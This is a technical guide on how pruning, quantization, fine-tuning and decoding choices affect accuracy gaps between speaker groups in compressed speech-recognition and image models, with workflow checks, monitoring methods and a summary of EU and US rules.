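A speech recognizer usually builds its transcript by adding the most likely next piece of text at each step. Beam search, which requires no training, instead keeps several partial transcripts and picks the one with the best overall score at the end, so an early mistake is easier to undo.

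Ginjala and colleagues tried this on Whisper-large-v3 after pruning half its weights. The table shows how much longer it would take to correct the transcript of a minute of speech from Black speakers than from Asian speakers, if each error took five seconds to fix.

| Transcripts kept at each step | Original model | Pruned model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1 seconds | 63.7 seconds | 111% |
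| 5 | 28.0 seconds | 51.9 seconds | 86% |

Beam search roughly doubled the computation needed to run the model. It reduced the damage from pruning, but pruning still affected Black speakers most. Their error rate rose by 5.63 points instead of 7.89, while no other group's rose by more than 1.3.

Each percentage in the table compares two models that use the same decoding. A developer who replaces the original model with the pruned one and adds beam search at the same time would see the difference grow by 72%, from 30.1 to 51.9 seconds. The extra computation for beam search could also cancel any gain in speed from pruning.

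Beam search was no more reliable for quantized models. In Whisper-large-v3, 4-bit NF4 quantization raised the ratio between the worst- and best-served accents on Common Voice by 14% when decoding kept one candidate transcript and by 30% when it kept five. In the other three combinations of model and test set, beam search left the effect of quantization unchanged or made it slightly smaller.

A keyword spotter doesn't write a transcript, so beam search can't help it. The nearest equivalent is to reset its threshold.

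### Fine-tuning without targeting a group

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, often on a smaller set of recordings. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces how many numbers must be trained. It keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices, called an adapter, to each selected weight matrix. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, the developer trains 2 × 2,048 × 16 = 65,536 numbers instead of 4.2 million.

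Kolluri and colleagues added LoRA adapters to the language model in their recognizer. They trained them together with the projector on the same 100 hours of Common Voice as before, without using group labels. The results on Fair-Speech, before and after adding LoRA, were:

| Encoder layers removed | WER, Black speakers | WER, Asian speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.2% → 24.4% | 13.7% → 11.1% | 13.5 → 13.3 | 1.99 → 2.20 |
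| 2 | 28.1% → 26.4% | 13.1% → 11.2% | 15.0 → 15.2 | 2.15 → 2.36 |
| 4 | 34.3% → 32.5% | 16.3% → 14.2% | 18.0 → 18.3 | 2.10 → 2.29 |
| 6 | 42.8% → 41.7% | 22.2% → 18.5% | 20.6 → 23.2 | 1.93 → 2.25 |
| 8 | 51.0% → 49.3% | 26.5% → 22.2% | 24.5 → 27.1 | 1.92 → 2.22 |

The ratio rose in every row. With up to four layers removed, both groups improved by about 2 to 3 points, which raised the ratio because Asian speakers started with fewer errors. With six or eight layers removed, Asian speakers improved by about 4 points and Black speakers by only 1 to 2, so the difference between the groups grew as well.

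Kolluri and colleagues report that LoRA lowered the error rate for every group, but in their tables the rate for Native Hawaiian speakers rose from 13.4% to 13.8% with the full encoder and from 13.7% to 14.4% with two layers removed. This group has only 969 recordings, so chance could explain both increases.

This kind of repair can bring the average error rate close to the original model's while leaving one group with more errors than before. With four layers removed and LoRA added, the average error rate was 22.3%, compared with 21.6% for the original model. White, Hispanic and Native American speakers had fewer errors than with the original model, but the rate for Black speakers was 32.5%, up from 27.2%.

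One possible reason is that the adapters come after the encoder. If the shortened encoder no longer distinguishes two sounds in someone's speech, the language model can only predict from context which one the person said. The LoRA versions also trained for four passes through the data instead of two, so some of the general improvement may come from longer training.

### Fine-tuning for under-represented speakers

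Shekoufandeh, Boersma and van den Bosch (2025), in *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper*, chose about 59 hours of Dutch training speech to cover groups whose speech Whisper recognized poorly: children, older people and non-native speakers. They fine-tuned Whisper large-v2 first on each of four groups separately, then on all four together.

| Group | WER before | Fine-tuned on that group | Fine-tuned on all four |
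|---|---|---|---|
| Non-native adults | 42.1% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Non-native children | 38.5% | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Native speakers over 65 | 28.7% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Native children | 26.1% | 5.5% | 5.0% |

Training on all four groups cut the gap in error rates between non-native adults and native children from about 16 percentage points to 9. The ratio between the two rates rose from 1.6 to 2.8 because native children's error rate fell by a larger proportion. But non-native adults also improved, from more than four wrong words in ten to about one in seven, so the higher ratio is a poor reason to reject this repair.

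Some of the improvement did not require training on speakers from the same group. Fine-tuning only on older native speakers gave non-native adults about half of the full improvement, lowering their error rate to 28.2%. Shekoufandeh and colleagues suggest that the model may have adapted to the many short, spontaneous sentences in this collection.

These results may be better than a developer would get with new users. The training and test recordings come from the same collection, and the researchers don't mention keeping each speaker's recordings in only one of the two sets. The collection also has no adult native speakers under 65, so a developer would need to test the model on such speakers to find out whether it became less accurate for them.

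The Dutch experiment therefore doesn't prove that it did better than LoRA because it used the right speakers. Kolluri and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on another, and adapted a model whose encoder had already been partly pruned. A fairer test would fine-tune the same pruned model twice, once on general speech and once on the same number of hours of speech from the worst-served group.

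If a codec causes the errors, the developer can fine-tune the codec instead of the recognizer. Okocha and Grant added LoRA adapters to the DAC codec at 8 kilobits per second and trained them on 34.6 hours of African-accented speech. Whisper-large-v3's error rate on 49 separate conversations fell from 21.2% to 17.8%, compared with 17.3% on uncompressed audio. Fine-tuning the whole codec, which has about 100 times as many trainable parameters as the adapters, lowered the error rate only to 19.4%.

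With a second recognizer, Parakeet, the adapted codec lowered the error rate from 12.5% to 11.5%, compared with 11.4% on uncompressed sound. For both recognizers, it recovered most of the accuracy lost to compression. The size of the original loss is uncertain because the paper gives two conflicting error rates for this codec setting. The experiment also included no other speakers for comparison, so it does not show that the gap between groups narrowed.

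### Compression methods that use group information

Some compression methods are designed to keep accuracy from falling more for some groups than for others. Most need a group label for every training example, or at least for a sample from each group, and the evidence for them comes mainly from image data.

Following their theory of pruning, Tran and colleagues first proposed training the network so that every group's loss had the same slope and curvature as the loss on the whole dataset. Computing these at every training step took more than ten times as long as a simpler version, which requires each group's loss to equal the average loss. In outline, training then minimizes:

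total loss = average loss + Σ μ(g) × |loss of group g − average loss|

Training adjusts the weight μ(g), which sets the penalty for group g. The developer can apply the penalty to the full network before pruning, to the pruned network, or to both. The table gives the results for the small network that predicts ethnicity from photographs. Each cell shows overall accuracy, followed by the gap between the best- and worst-served age groups.

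| Sparsity | No penalty | Penalty after pruning | Penalty before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54.6%, 17.9 points | 53.8%, 17.2 points | 52.5%, 17.0 points |
| 50% | 54.5%, 18.6 points | 53.2%, 16.1 points | 54.1%, 14.4 points |
| 70% | 52.9%, 15.2 points | 49.7%, 16.3 points | 50.8%, 15.6 points |
| 90% | 55.9%, 13.4 points | 47.2%, 5.0 points | 48.4%, 7.3 points |

The penalty worked best at 50% sparsity, where using it twice narrowed the gap by 4.2 points and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.4. At 70%, it widened the gap and lowered accuracy. At 90%, using it after pruning narrowed the gap by 8.4 points but lowered overall accuracy by 8.7.

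Overall accuracy must lie between that of the best- and worst-served groups, so at 90% the best-served group must have lost at least 3.7 points, and the worst-served group gained at most 4.7 points and may have gained nothing.

If the penalty is large, making one group's loss worse can lower the total that training minimizes. Suppose group A makes up 80% of the data and has a loss of 0.3, while group B has a loss of 0.8. The average loss is 0.4, and the two groups differ from it by 0.1 and 0.4. If μ is 1 for both groups, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. Raising A's loss to 0.8 would remove the penalty and lower the total to 0.8, although neither group would be better off. If μ is 0.5, the total starts at 0.65, so the same change would raise it to 0.8.

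*FairPrune* (2022) introduced a method for skin-disease models that deliberately removes weights the better-served group relies on. It scores each weight as follows and prunes those with the lowest scores:

score = ½ × (change in the weight)² × (curvature for worse-served group − β × curvature for better-served group)

The setting β controls how much of the better-served group's accuracy the developer will give up. *FairQuantize*, by Guo, Jia and colleagues, uses the same score to choose which weights to round to a power of two. Rounding changes a weight less than deleting it does, so the method can adjust the network more finely.

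FairGRAPE, the pruning method of Lin, Kim and Joo, estimates how important each weight is to each group. It then repeatedly finds the group for which pruning has removed the largest share of this importance, and keeps the remaining weight that is most important to that group. In the gender test, its accuracy for Black people was 85.4%, barely above SNIP's 85.2%. Its lead over SNIP was much larger when the task was to predict race, with accuracy for the worst-served group of 47.5%, compared with 34.8% for SNIP.

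Woergaard and Selvan give more bits to the parts of a network that matter most to any one group. On photographs of skin conditions, rounding every weight of a ResNet-18 network to 4 bits cut accuracy for the worst-served group from 44.1% to 19.0%. Their method, with an average of 4.07 bits, reached 41.5%. But it also included ten passes through the training data that the 4-bit version did not get, so the allocation of bits explains only part of the difference.

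Two other methods use group information in quantization. *Explaining How Quantization Disparately Skews a Model* (2025) proposes changing how often each group's examples appear in training and how much its errors count. *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) compares pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "he" and "she", while rounding a language model's weights. It aims to reduce stereotypes, not differences in accuracy between users.

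### Searching over compression settings

Guo and Shi (2026), in *FairCompressAgent*, combined several of these methods in one search. A language model proposes a compression setting, software builds and tests the compressed model, and the language model uses the result to choose the next setting. The options include pruning, quantization and low-rank factorization, which replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two smaller ones. The factorization comes from *FairLRF* (2025), which reduces the group gap but slightly lowers precision.

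Guo and Shi tested 40 settings on a network that recognizes 114 skin conditions, and compared its results on lighter and darker skin. They measured the gap as the difference between the two groups in the share of true cases detected for each condition. Ten settings kept the gap no larger than the original and lost at most one percentage point of precision. None of those ten used only pruning or only quantization. No setting met a stricter requirement of a gap of at most 0.20 and at least 20% less storage, because the smallest gap was 0.217.

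The selected model used factorization and took up 60% less storage. On the validation images, its gap fell from 0.225 to 0.217. On separate test images, it fell from 0.265 to 0.256, and precision rose from 52.8% to 53.6%. The improvement is encouraging but small. The dataset averages only about 145 images per condition across training, validation and testing, so a change of 0.009 could easily be due to chance.

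The language model found this setting after testing about seven candidates, which took 14 minutes plus about five minutes of planning. At the same speed, testing all 40 would take about 75 minutes. A developer could test all 40 in a search this small, but an automated search would save more time when each candidate takes hours to train.

### Collecting data and retraining

If every candidate model is inaccurate for the same group even before compression, the developer probably needs more recordings from that group. The Dutch study had between 9 and 25 hours per group, which a small company could collect. That was enough to adapt a large model already trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech. But a small wake-word model trained from scratch needs recordings of many different people saying the wake phrase.

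After retraining, the developer has to compress the model and measure the gap again, because pruning or quantization could undo part of the improvement.

### Telling a repair from levelling down

A gap can close because the worst-served group's results improve or because the best-served group's results get worse. The second case is called levelling down. The table shows changes in percentage points, and positive numbers mean better performance. The FairPrune and FairQuantize rows use F1 multiplied by 100. F1 combines precision with the share of true cases found. Both sets of scores come from Guo, Jia and colleagues.

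| Change | Worst-served group | Best-served group | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Whisper on four Dutch groups | +28.1 | +21.1 | −7.0 | Repair |
| FairQuantize on skin photographs | +2.0 | −0.9 | −2.9 | Repair, at some cost to the other group |
| LoRA with eight encoder layers removed | +1.7 | +4.3 | +2.6 | Both groups improve, but the gap widens |
| *FairPrune* on skin lesions | −0.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 | Levelling down |
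| Rounding TinyViT to 4 bits | −48.0 | −58.7 | −10.7 | Levelling down |

Woergaard and Selvan tested another small image network, TinyViT. Its gap shrank from 12.6 to 1.9 points because its average accuracy fell from 56.3% to 3.0%. Judged by the gap alone, this useless model would be the fairest of all the versions they tested on that dataset.

The first column to check is the one for the worst-served group. If its value is negative, the change is not a repair, even if it narrows the gap. If its value is positive but the other group's is negative, as with FairQuantize, the developer has to decide whether the first group's gain justifies the other's loss.

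Extra training can also make a repair look better than it is. FairQuantize raised F1 on skin lesions from 0.723 to 0.856 for men and from 0.746 to 0.834 for women, but Guo and colleagues attribute much of this gain to retraining. On the same dataset, Woergaard and Selvan found that a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.8% at full precision to 84.9% after quantization and further training. A developer can isolate the effect of the group-aware method by comparing the repaired model with an ordinary compressed model given the same amount of extra training.

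Fairness penalties need the same check when the developer sets their strength. As Woergaard and Selvan increased their penalty, the difference between groups generally shrank, but at the highest settings accuracy also fell noticeably for the worst-served group. They chose a moderate value. A developer can find one by raising the penalty in small steps and stopping before the worst-served group's accuracy on validation speakers begins to fall.

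## Where to check for gaps in the workflow

A gap is easier to fix while the team can still change the decision that caused it. If a team discovers in release week that an 8 kHz microphone signal makes its model much less accurate for children, it may have to either delay the release or ship a flawed product. The table lists five checks in workflow order.

| When | Compare with | Measure | Stop if | Who decides |
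|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input fixed | The same network trained on the best input the device can record | Change in each group's error, averaged over seeds | Any group's error rises by more than the tolerance | Hardware and model leads together |
| Training finished | The model now in use, or the largest one the team can train | Each group's error | Any group is already above the limit | Model lead |
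| Each compression step | The model before that step, and the uncompressed model | Paired change in each group's error | The rise could exceed the tolerance | Model lead, with exceptions going to the product owner |
| Selection | Other candidates that fit the device | Worst-group error on validation speakers | No candidate is within the limit | Product owner |
| Final file on the device | The same model's results on a computer | Each group's error, with false rejects and false accepts separate | Any group is above the limit, or the results differ for no known reason | Someone outside the model team who can delay the release |

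The limit is the highest error rate the team will accept for any group, and the tolerance is the largest rise it will accept from one decision. The team should write both down before the first test, when nobody knows which models they will rule out. The limit depends on the use. For example, Hutiri and colleagues consider missing the word "help" in an emergency service worse than switching on the lights by mistake.

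A small test set can miss a large rise in error, so a rise shouldn't pass just because it isn't statistically significant. It is safer to require the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rise to stay below the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 1 percentage point, and compression switches the model's answer between right and wrong on 6% of a group's recordings. With 1,000 independent recordings, the interval extends about 1.5 points either side of the measured change, so the model fails even if its measured error doesn't rise. With a little over 2,300 recordings, a model with no measured rise would just pass.

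Small rises in the gap also add up. Three compression steps that each add 0.9 points would each pass a 1-point tolerance, but together they add 2.7 points. The team therefore needs a second tolerance for the total rise since training.

The engineer who has to meet the memory budget has a strong reason to accept a compressed model, so somebody else should approve exceptions. But Ginjala and colleagues warn against using their results to argue for withholding compressed speech recognition, because a compressed model is often the only kind that can reach the speakers it serves worst. The person deciding should therefore see the alternatives, such as using 8 bits instead of 4 or offering the feature only on devices with more memory.

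### Testing the file that runs on the device

A model can behave differently on the device than on the developer's computer. The conversion software may round numbers differently, and the device may compute the input features with its own code. Hutiri and colleagues cite earlier research in which the sampling rate varied with a device's sensors and with what else the system was doing. They also describe models that skip part of their computation when resources are short. If a product uses such a model, the team should repeat the test in low-power mode, because skipping computation may reduce accuracy more for one group than for another.

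The software around the model can also cause gaps. Lin and colleagues note that programs that detect the end of an utterance are designed for typical pause lengths, so they cut off people who pause mid-sentence for cognitive reasons. Testing the model on complete recordings would not show this problem.

The team can first feed the test recordings directly into the device's software and compare each output with the computer's. It can then play a smaller set through a loudspeaker so that the test includes the microphone. If the gap widens only in the loudspeaker test, the likely cause is the microphone or the audio processing. The team should save the cutoff and a checksum of the file (a short code that changes if the file does) so it can later confirm that it shipped what it tested.

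### What the variance analysis suggests testing first

Few teams can examine every choice equally closely. Hutiri and colleagues' analysis of variance, which compares the choices by their sums of squares, gives some guidance on which to check first, at least for gender gaps in small keyword spotters.

Suppose two models at 16 kHz have biases of 0.01 and 0.03, and two at 8 kHz have biases of 0.05 and 0.07. The overall average is 0.04, and the squared distances of the four biases from it add up to 0.0020. Replacing each bias with the average for its sample rate, 0.02 or 0.06, puts every model 0.02 from the overall average, so the sum of squares for sample rate is 4 × 0.02² = 0.0016. Sample rate therefore accounts for 80% of the variation in bias.

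The table gives the real figures. The percentages are calculated from the published sums of squares and the share of variation each analysis explains.

| Source of variation | Bias after training | Change in bias from pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 62.4 (59%) | 23.0 (9%) |
| Architecture | 0.97 (1%) | 2.0 (1%) |
| Sample rate | 0.48 (under 1%) | – |
| Sparsity | – | 23.9 (10%) |
| Learning rate during pruning | – | 15.0 (6%) |
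| Bias before pruning | – | 8.5 (3%) |
| Unexplained | 35.4 (34%) | 105.5 (42%) |

Most of the rest probably comes from combinations of choices, such as high sparsity with a small learning rate.

After training, the accuracy gap between groups depends far more on the dataset than on any engineering choice. A team should test on speakers from its own market, in the language it will ship, and not assume that settings with a small gap on English will also have a small gap on German. But the figure doesn't prove that better training data would close the gap, because each dataset also had its own language, keywords and test speakers, and the analysis counts all of these as "dataset". Hutiri and colleagues suspect that the unusual Kinyarwanda results account for much of the effect.

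In pruning, sparsity and learning rate affect bias about as much as the dataset does, so a team that prunes should test these two settings before the pruning schedule or frequency. The change in bias from pruning had a standard deviation of about 0.14, compared with 0.08 for bias after training. Heavy pruning with small learning rates produced much of that variation.

The percentages depend on the values the researchers tried and the groups they compared. Pruning hardly changed typical bias at 20% and 50% sparsity, so sparsity's share would have been much smaller if the study had tested only those levels. Including a 4 kHz sample rate would probably have raised the share for sample rate. The analysis covers only gender, and a low sample rate is a bigger problem for children's speech, so the input check is still worth doing despite sample rate's small share here.

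The analysis also shows that the settings predict a gap poorly. Among models trained on the same dataset, the settings explain about 88% of the variation in accuracy but only 17% of the variation in reliability bias. The other 83% includes chance in training, noise in the test data and any combinations of settings that the analysis left out.

### What the checks cost

Hutiri and colleagues recommend a much smaller plan for developers than the one they followed themselves. It uses MFCCs and one window function, and tries:

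2 numbers of mel bands × 2 numbers of coefficients × 4 frame lengths × 3 frame steps = 48 models

This number is for one architecture at one sample rate. The team then picks three models for accuracy and three by the tolerance rule. For a target sparsity below 50%, it prunes each of the six models with two pruning frequencies and two learning rates, for 24 runs. Above 50%, it uses only the largest learning rate, which halves the number of runs to 12.

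The total is at most 72 runs, compared with up to 1,512 in the original study for one dataset, architecture and sample rate. The researchers also chose among three learning rates for each trained model, and a team that tries all three needs 144 training runs instead of 48. Each model takes a couple of minutes to train. At two minutes per run, training and pruning with all three learning rates would take about five and a half hours on one graphics processor.

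A team could use the plan's 48 models better by fixing frame length, which had no significant effect on accuracy or reliability bias. That would leave 12 settings, and the team could train each from four random seeds. Because so much of the variation within a dataset is unexplained, the extra seeds would probably be more informative than four frame lengths.

Larger models take more computing time to test, but still not very much. Ginjala and colleagues used about 150 hours on A100 graphics processors for their whole Whisper study. They compared 76 combinations of compressed model and test set with uncompressed versions, so each combination took about two hours on average.

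Recruiting speakers is usually the larger expense, because detecting a gap of a few points can take hundreds of people per group. The team can use the same validation speakers for the first four checks and pay for them only once, but the final check needs separate test speakers.

### If the team can afford only one check

A small team that can run only one check should test the final compressed model, on the device if possible. Its error rates are the ones users will experience, and they reflect the combined effects of the data, input, architecture and compression. A test of the uncompressed model can't show whether compression harms one group, and average error may not show it either.

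A check after compression can find gaps that pruning adds, which a check straight after training would miss. It can also find gaps that come from the data, since these will usually still be present after compression. The dataset's large effect after training in the variance analysis is therefore not a reason to check then instead.

A more serious objection is that a late check leaves little time to fix a gap and doesn't identify its cause. The team can leave more time for fixes by compressing and testing a rough prototype early, then repeating the test on the final version. It can also run the uncompressed model on the same recordings to see whether the gap existed before compression. This extra run adds only computing time.

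The need for this check varies with the compression method. For each combination of Whisper model and test set, Ginjala and colleagues checked whether any group's error rate had changed significantly:

| Compression | Combinations with at least one significant change |
|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | 6 of 21 |
| 4-bit quantization with HQQ | 15 of 21 |
| 4-bit quantization with NF4 | 18 of 21 |
| Pruning half the weights | 13 of 13 |

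A significant change may be small and doesn't always widen the gap, but a team that prunes or uses 4 bits should expect some group's results to change. With 8 bits, there is a reasonable chance of no measurable difference.

### Downloaded models

Many teams download a model instead of training one. According to Ginjala and colleagues, people download Whisper-large-v3 alone more than four million times a month from the Hugging Face Hub, a site for sharing models. The site also offers many versions that other people have quantized, pruned or distilled. Published error rates for the original model don't apply to these versions.

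A team that downloads a compressed model should also download the original and run both on recordings of its own test speakers. If the original is too large for its computers, the team can rent a server for a few hours. When no original is available, the team can still measure each group's error and compare the model with other downloads of similar size. It won't know which earlier choice caused a gap, but it can avoid the worst model. A team that buys a model should ask the supplier for each group's error rate on the exact version it will receive, and check a sample itself.

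Teams new to this work can use the 23 reusable patterns in *Design Patterns for Detecting and Mitigating Bias in Edge AI*, which Hutiri (2023) condensed from 106 examples in existing software tools. The thesis combines some of these patterns into two step-by-step recipes, one for measuring bias and one for building a test set. Hutiri tried the recipes on pretrained speaker-verification models, so they suit teams without access to the training process.

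Model publishers don't know how other people will compress their models. Ginjala and colleagues recommend testing at least one version below 8 bits and one pruned version, which is good advice for publishers. But a team shipping a product should test the version it ships, even if the publisher has tested a similar one.

### Changes after release

A product's model rarely stays the same for years. These changes should trigger a new test:

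- **New weights or compression software.** Run the old and new files on the same recordings, and compare each group's errors. The comparison should include updates that supposedly change only speed.
- **A new cutoff.** Recalculate false rejects and false accepts from stored scores. This doesn't require running the model again.
- **A new microphone or noise filter.** Play the test recordings through the new hardware, or make new ones with it.
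- **A new language or country.** Recruit new speakers, because the old test set can't represent them.

Problems can also appear when the product hasn't changed. Lin and colleagues call this emergent bias, such as when a system trained on people reading aloud is used on spontaneous speech or speech affected by a motor disorder. The test set may have the same weakness as the training data, so the team also needs information from real use.

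### Monitoring when audio stays on the device

If recordings never leave the device, the team can't transcribe them or listen for an accent. The device can still count events that suggest a failure, such as a second attempt within a few seconds, or a button press just after a score slightly below the cutoff. Hutiri and colleagues note that repeated attempts use power, so people for whom the model works badly may also get shorter battery life.

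The average of these counts can hide a problem on a small share of devices. If 95% of devices record 2 retries per 100 activations and the other 5% record 20, the average is 2.9, which may look harmless. The team should therefore look at the distribution across devices. It should also track how many people switch the feature off, because they stop producing retries, which makes the figures look better.

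Even the counts can be sensitive. One solution is to have each device add chance to its answer. The team might ask whether more than a tenth of activations needed a retry. Each device flips a virtual coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails flips again to choose yes or no at random. No single answer then reveals much about its owner, but the team can estimate the true share:

true share = 2 × (share answering yes − 0.25)

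If 27.5% of devices report yes, the estimate is 5%. With 10,000 devices, the estimate's standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, so a region at 5% would be easy to tell apart from one at 10%.

Region is a poor substitute for accent, though, and people retry for many reasons. The most reliable option is a panel of volunteers who state their accent, age and other attributes, and agree to save recordings for a few weeks each year. It should include people who have stopped using the feature. The panel can supply recordings of attempts the device missed, which it would normally discard.

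### What rules and standards ask for

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain safety laws. They include having practices to detect, prevent and correct bias that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination.

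Most wake-word and dictation features will probably fall outside both categories. In the product category, an AI component is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. The amendment clarifies that a function intended only for convenience or user assistance is not a safety function. A voice-operated emergency alarm is more likely to count as one, because it is meant to reduce a risk to health.

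The biometric uses on the AI Act's list are remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition, so checking that a voice belongs to a phone's owner isn't on it. But a phone that guesses its owner's ethnicity from their voice to set a group-specific cutoff might count as a categorisation system. The Act's definition exempts categorisation only if it is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's edition of the amended Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

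The Act's definitions don't mention compression, but they seem to cover compressed models. They define testing data as data for an independent evaluation of the AI system before it goes on the market, and the compressed model is the version that goes on the market. A company that puts a downloaded model into a product under its own name can also be the legally responsible provider, even if the Act's open-source exemption covers the original publisher.

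Compressing a high-risk system after release could bring further duties. A change counts as a substantial modification if it wasn't planned in the original assessment and it affects compliance. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Neither rule specifies whether going from 8 bits to 4 would count as such a change, so a company would be wise to include planned compression in its first assessment. Providers must also monitor high-risk systems in use, and the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan.

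The European Union's amendment now lets developers of AI systems that aren't high-risk, such as ordinary voice products, use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct certain serious biases, but doesn't require them to. The use must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The developer can't share the data with other parties, and must delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The deletion rule makes this permission awkward for a test set that a team wants to reuse for every update, so explicit consent from a paid panel is often a more practical legal basis.

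Standards are voluntary and more general. ISO/IEC TS 12791 (ISO, 2024) offers ways to reduce unwanted bias throughout the life cycle of classification and regression systems. Keyword spotting and speaker verification are classification tasks, and the life cycle should include compression, though the published scope doesn't mention it. The European version, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TS 12791:2024* (2024), isn't linked to any directive or regulation, so following it doesn't create a legal presumption that a product complies with the AI Act.

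The main voluntary guide in the United States is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It recommends that organisations evaluate bias and measure performance under conditions similar to actual use, which for a phone feature means testing the compressed model. NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, so a team that cites the framework in its test plan should record which version it used.
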